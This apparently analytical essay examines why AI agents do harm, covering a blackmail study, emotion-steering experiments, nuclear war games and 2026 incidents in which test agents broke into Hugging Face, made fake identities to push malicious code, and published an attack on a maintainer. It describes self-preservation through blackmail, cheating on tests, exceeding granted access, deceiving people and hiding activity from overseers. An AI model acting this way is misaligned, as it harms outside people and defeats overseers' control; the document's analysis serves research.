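Agents can also learn to attack without having learned anything from human text. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train two agents in a simple computer game, rewarding them only for collecting apples. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily removed the other agent from the game. Firing earned no reward, but removing the other agent left more apples for the one that fired.

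The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but fired more often when apples were scarce. This is good evidence that a change in payoff can produce aggression without any human-like anger, much as the theory of proactive aggression predicts. However, the game doesn't fully separate gain from defence. Both agents had a beam, so an agent might have learned to fire first partly to avoid being hit. Giving only one agent a beam would remove that reason.

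Julien Perolat and colleagues used a similar game with a larger group of agents and apples that stopped growing back if the agents picked too many. The agents learned to drive one another away from the apples with the beam, which made the supply last longer because fewer agents were picking at any one time. So in that game, the group could benefit from aggression that each agent had learned for its own gain.

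### Blackmail and steered emotions

In the best-known tests of harmful behaviour in language models, the victim is a person. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model running a fictional company's email reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model with another AI system. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version of the scenario.

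Lynch and colleagues varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal they had given the model, and whether the model faced replacement. Either the conflict or the threat of replacement was enough to lead some models to blackmail, and removing both largely stopped it.

This experiment also tests payoff, since the models resorted to blackmail when it could protect something. The blackmail is mostly proactive, because its purpose is to change the executive's mind. It also resembles a pre-emptive attack, because the model acts before the executive can carry out his plan. But the model doesn't need to guess what he intends, because he states it in his emails. The experiment therefore involves no hostile attribution and can't show whether a model would hold back if the planned replacement turned out to be a misunderstanding.

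Anthropic later used the scenario to test whether something like an emotion can affect the choice. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics per emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. To check that these directions reflected meaning, they varied the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, activity rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction.

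Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails, so the experiment is evidence of what can cause this behaviour, not of how common it is.

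The effect of anger is more relevant to reactive aggression. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail. With strong steering, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which hurt the executive but meant it could no longer threaten him with exposure. This shift from a harmful strategy to harm that no longer served the model's goal resembles the difference between proactive and reactive aggression in people.

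However, strong steering can damage a model's reasoning in general, and a model that can no longer plan might give away its secret for that reason alone. Abdurahman and colleagues report that strong steering sometimes made their model's responses incoherent. Comparing steering towards "angry" with equally strong steering towards an emotion unrelated to harm would help to rule this explanation out.

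The researchers also increased activity along the "angry" direction directly instead of provoking the model. To show that provocation leads a model to retaliate through something like anger, they would have to provoke it, see that activity rise, and then test whether reducing the activity reduces retaliation. For desperation, Anthropic did report that activity along the corresponding direction rose as the model considered its situation and chose blackmail, and that adding to this activity made blackmail more common.

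Even then, the comparison with human anger would be loose. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or writing at that moment, and found no lasting internal mood. A person can stay angry for days, whereas a model might have to work out again from its log that someone had wronged it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the directions affect what the model writes but do not reorganise its attention, how fast it decides and its motivation in the way emotions do in animals. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

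Wu and Shi also used steering, but to change judgements. Pushing Gemma's activity towards an intent to harm raised its ratings of the doctor's malice to the human level. The push was not very specific, because it also raised the ratings of self-interest and of concern for others. Wu and Shi did not give the model anything to attack, while Anthropic changed emotions and measured harm. Combining the two methods would test hostile attribution in an AI agent directly, by steering its judgement of a rival's motive, keeping the payoffs fixed, and counting its attacks.

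### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations combine threats, accidents and deadlines in the same game. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early one in 2024, with language models controlling eight imaginary countries. The models tended to escalate, even when the game began without an attack. That escalation can't have started as retaliation, though it could have started from fear or ambition.

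Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the actions.

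In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a local conflict. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. If the models were escalating to deter each other, it usually didn't work. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks with a known response, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them.

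The forecasts give a rough measure of how much hostility each model expected.

| Model | How far opponents' actions exceeded the forecast, on average | Share of games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43 points | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 points | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 points | 79% |

Two of the three models fit the idea that perceiving hostility leads to attack. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression and used tactical nuclear weapons least, while Gemini overestimated it and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war. But Claude used tactical nuclear weapons most often even though its forecasts were about right on average, which exaggerated fear of the opponent can't explain. Three models are also far too few to establish a relation, and a model's forecast of what an opponent will do doesn't show what motive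 the model attributes to it.

Payne included accidents in the game, which had a small probability of replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident, so the opponent faced an ambiguous provocation. Because accidents and deliberate attacks looked the same to opponents, comparing their responses to the two can't show whether intent matters. Testing that would require telling some opponents which attacks were accidents.

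In Dodge's puzzle experiment, the friendly rival apologised and nobody retaliated. In Payne's examples, however, the models considered how accidents could be useful. GPT-5.2 noted that its own accident might make it seem unpredictable to its opponent, and Claude suggested that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate threat.

Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline, which is relevant to the last-round test. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its highest action in a typical game rose from 175, a show of nuclear force, to 900, close to the top of the scale. Both of its all-out nuclear wars were accidents, since it had chosen less extreme actions, 950 in one case and 725 in the other.

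This change looks more like the pursuit of gain than revenge. A player who is about to lose at the deadline risks little by escalating and may still win. Payne also points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. They were about crises such as the survival of a regime, which may have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive regardless of the deadline.

One scenario, called First Strike Fear, centred on the danger of being attacked first. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, wrote on the fourth turn that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. Claude was describing Jervis's security dilemma, and recognising it seems to have helped in that game. In another game, Claude recognised that it was in a spiral of escalation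 but escalated anyway because backing down would look weak.

### Role-play, suspicion of a test and stated reasons

Payne's models were also playing assigned roles. Their prompts described one leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Gemini then wrote that its unpredictability was a useful tool, and Claude cited its "role as aggressor" as a reason to attack. In such cases the motive came at least partly from the prompts. But the prompts don't fully explain how far the models escalated. In one scenario about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear war in a 16-turn game.

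A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the difference doesn't prove that suspicion prevented blackmail. If suspicion did prevent it, tests that look artificial would understate how often models do harm. A nuclear war game could instead overstate it, because a model that knows no one can die may treat escalation as a legitimate move, as people may when they set the noise level in a laboratory game.

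Most of these researchers also rely on the reasons models write for their decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify about 3,200 explanations by whether they mentioned the remaining time or the opponent's likely strategy. They conclude that this reasoning helps to determine the decisions, partly because it changes with the conditions. This is plausible because a language model's choice can depend on anything it has already written. But the conditions could have affected the explanation and the choice separately. Researchers could test this by changing a written reason, letting the model continue from it, and seeing whether the choice changes.

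A model's explanation of its behaviour can leave out a cause. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Steering it towards "desperate" made it cheat more, but in some runs its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation. Someone reading that reasoning would have thought the cheating was coldly calculated. An agent's calm explanation of an attack is therefore weak evidence that nothing like anger or fear contributed to it.

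A generous explanation is also weak evidence of a generous judgement. Gemma rated the sense of duty of the doctor who reported the fraud inside his clinic at 1.18 on Wu and Shi's scale, but the probe's reading was only 0.69. Its low ratings of malice, however, matched its internal activity. If an agent writes that it trusts a rival, researchers should also measure how it behaves when trusting that rival could harm it.

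## Recorded incidents involving AI agents and bots

Incidents outside the laboratory can have real victims, but nobody designed them to distinguish between motives. Investigators must infer why an agent did harm from what happened beforehand, what the agent stood to gain and what it wrote at the time. The programs in the oldest well-studied case wrote no reasons for their actions.

### Bots that undid each other's edits

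Volunteers write bots for repetitive jobs on Wikipedia, such as repairing links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, examined reverts, or edits that undo an earlier edit, in several language versions. Over ten years on the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times. Part of the gap exists because bots make far more edits than people do. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years, and the study concluded that even well-meant bots can end up in "continuous disagreement".

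Suppose one bot changes a link to point to page A, and another changes the same link to point to page B. Each treats the other's edit as an error to correct, so the link can change back and forth until someone rewrites one of the bots' rules. Neither bot has information about the other's intent or gains anything by winning, so a conflict like this requires neither hostile attribution nor expected gain. It also isn't aggression as psychologists define it, because neither bot aims to harm anyone.

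Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker doubted that such fights were common. Their paper *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) examined how many of the reverts were genuine conflicts, in which the bots' code reflected opposing views on how to write Wikipedia, and concluded that most were routine maintenance. For example, a bot called Addbot removed huge numbers of links between language versions after Wikipedia had moved those links to a central database. Earlier bots had added the links, so the records show one bot undoing the work of others, although the links were just out of date. Counting such reverts as fights would overstate how often bots conflict.

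### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private data and code. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains their findings.

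Hugging Face had not provoked the agents. The trouble began when agents given impossible tasks in the ExploitGym test looked for ways to cheat. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they knew how to calculate the flag for any task.

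The agents didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. So a false belief helped cause the attack, but it was an outcome expectancy about the scorer, not a belief about Hugging Face's intentions.

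The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers wrote down during the hour when most joined. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
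| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list of motives includes neither a grievance against Hugging Face nor fear of it. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. Press accounts in July had emphasized the search for answers. Fortune (2026), for instance, described models searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Both motives are about gain, though they are hard to separate and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

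The attack on Hugging Face was closer to theft than to a clear case of proactive aggression, because the agents mostly wanted something the company had and harming it was of no use to them. A Hugging Face employee described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things". One agent in METR's records realised that it could restart or delete the company's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen access. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR describes only one that refused to take part for that reason.

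Their behaviour after setbacks also fits a motive of gain better than one of anger. An agent that had coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running, blocking their goal in a way that Dollard thought would lead to aggression. In METR's examples, one agent decided to wait, another guessed that the service was overloaded, and a third told the others that its access no longer worked. But these are only three agents, and most of the attackers had stopped running a day earlier.

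### Gain for the group, and suspicion within it

It is less clear whose gain the agents were pursuing. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent still had a large budget when others urged it to do the same. It hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

That agent had already seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have and believed that the scorer would fail it anyway, so it thought it had little to lose. But that doesn't explain why it would help the others. In Fontaine and Dodge's model, the agent must also have placed some value on other agents' scores. It may instead have been following an instruction, since messages on the board often read like assignments. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

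The same records contain something close to an ambiguous provocation between AI agents. One agent found that somebody had changed files it had told the others to leave alone, and as a result its program would now do the wrong thing. In METR's paraphrase, the agent concluded that someone "reckless or malign" had made the change. This conclusion allowed for carelessness, so it was not quite hostile attribution. The agent planned to restore the files and post a veto, and the excerpt includes no plan to retaliate.

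On 13 July, another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. A different agent considered whether a message came from an agent that was "maliciously/spoofing". The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a sender prove its identity. At least 19 of them published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The wary agent in the cluster could likewise make a small effort to find out whom to trust before deciding whether to strike.

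The agents had good reason to be restrained. They shared a goal, about 95% of them were copies of one model, and a fight would have delayed all of them. METR also picked these examples from a very large record and doesn't say how often suspicion arose or what usually followed. The examples show that an AI agent can suspect malice without attacking, but agents with competing owners might respond differently.

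### Fake identities and an unwilling maintainer

Later that month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, discovered that some of its test agents had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which AISI gave agents open internet access and a cybersecurity challenge to solve on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outside people or organisations.

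In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but he refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The maintainer had done nothing to the agent beforehand, and AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task. As in the Hugging Face case, a faulty test may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

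The agent's behavior after someone publicly challenged the code is better evidence of whether it sought gain or revenge. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It kept trying to get the code accepted, whereas an angry person might have turned on the challenger. Its deception looks proactive because it used the fake identities to try to change the maintainer's decision.

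AISI is not sure how fully the agent understood that the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it may not have intended to harm anyone, and its behaviour would be closer to a bluff in a game.

Some agents also planted instructions for other people's AI tools to find and carry out. Of the 2026 incidents here, this comes closest to a conflict between AI agents with different owners, but the agents meant to use those tools, not to defeat them as rivals. Agents in separate AISI runs even cooperated. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

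### A maintainer who rejected an agent's code

The case that looks most like angry retaliation happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used graphing program matplotlib, closed an AI agent's request to contribute a change that would make the program faster. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published an attack on him, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). It had researched his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and some of its details were false.

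In its post, the agent attributed the rejection to his character, calling it "insecurity, plain and simple." It wrote that he felt threatened by AI, was protecting his "little fiefdom" and had acted out of prejudice.

Shambaugh had obviously closed the request on purpose, so only his motive was in question. He gives two reasons unrelated to fear. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. He says writing up the task took him longer than making the change himself would have. The agent's account was therefore a hostile judgement that ignored a better explanation. Gemma attributed malice less readily in Wu and Shi's experiment, but nobody there had rejected its own work.

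Shambaugh himself thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and its hostile judgement doesn't show that it wanted revenge instead. The best evidence for his view is a comment the agent left on the closed request. The programmer Simon Willison's blog reproduces the comment, in which the agent linked to its attack and added, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). The agent would have had no need to ask for this if it had only wanted to hurt Shambaugh.

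There is also evidence for retaliation. The attack followed a rejection, and a second post, with "Two Hours of War" in its title, listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned. Much of the first post was about Shambaugh's personality, which had no bearing on whether the code was good. If the agent only wanted the code accepted, it could have asked its owner to review the change and vouch for it, since part of the objection was that no human was involved. But this argument assumes that the agent was good at choosing means to an end, and a clumsy attempt at pressure can look the same as revenge.

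The agent's behaviour once its code had no chance of being accepted might have helped to show whether it attacked Shambaugh for revenge or to get the code accepted. Matplotlib's maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone. If the agent had kept attacking Shambaugh after that, revenge would be the better explanation. Instead, it apologised and kept offering code to other projects. However, Shambaugh doesn't say whether it apologised before or after the maintainers' decision, and a language model may apologise because people usually do when others object.

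The post was probably both retaliation and a way to apply pressure through the accusation of prejudice. If so, a hostile judgement was part of an attempt to gain something, which the simple pairing of beliefs with kinds of aggression doesn't allow for. Alternatively, a language model could have produced the post by imitating the many online posts that accuse someone of gatekeeping.

It is also uncertain how much of this was the agent's doing. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act on its own. Soon after the attack, Shambaugh considered that a human might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or that the behaviour might have developed from its personality file. The default file, which the agent can rewrite, includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking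 for help.

The owner came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. According to the news site The Decoder, he says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. Even if that is true, the personality he gave the agent could have encouraged the attack. Shambaugh notes that the owner switched between models from several companies and didn't explain why he left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

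### How far these cases generalise

None of these incidents is a fight between two language-model agents with different owners, like the weather agent and the bank agent. The victims in the 2026 incidents were people and organisations. Wikipedia's bots had different owners, but they were too simple to judge intent or weigh a payoff. An agent may treat another agent differently from how it treats a person, especially if the other agent can retaliate within seconds.

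The known incidents are also unrepresentative. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent attacked him in public and he wrote about it. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that quietly deleted a competitor's files might go unnoticed, so attacks that look angry are probably more likely to become public. The tests at OpenAI and AISI have the opposite bias. Each agent had a goal to pursue and nobody to resent, so any harm was likely to look like the pursuit of gain.

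AISI at least reports how many runs went as intended. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The Hugging Face agents were not independent either. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so their behaviour is closer to one decision that spread than to hundreds of separate decisions.

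In both tests, the agents acted as they did partly because people had told them to break into computer systems, although not the ones they attacked, and had switched off some of the filters that normally block such behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and notes the reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The incidents therefore can't show how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

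The records have weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The attackers had tampered with about 7% of the records, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique.

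Researchers could settle some of these questions by restarting the agents from just before they joined the attack and telling some of them that the scorer would accept the flags they already had. If those agents submitted their flags and did not attack Hugging Face, the expected gain would be the likely cause of the attack. But after the incident OpenAI deactivated the model that most of the attackers ran on and closed it to researchers, so METR couldn't test this.
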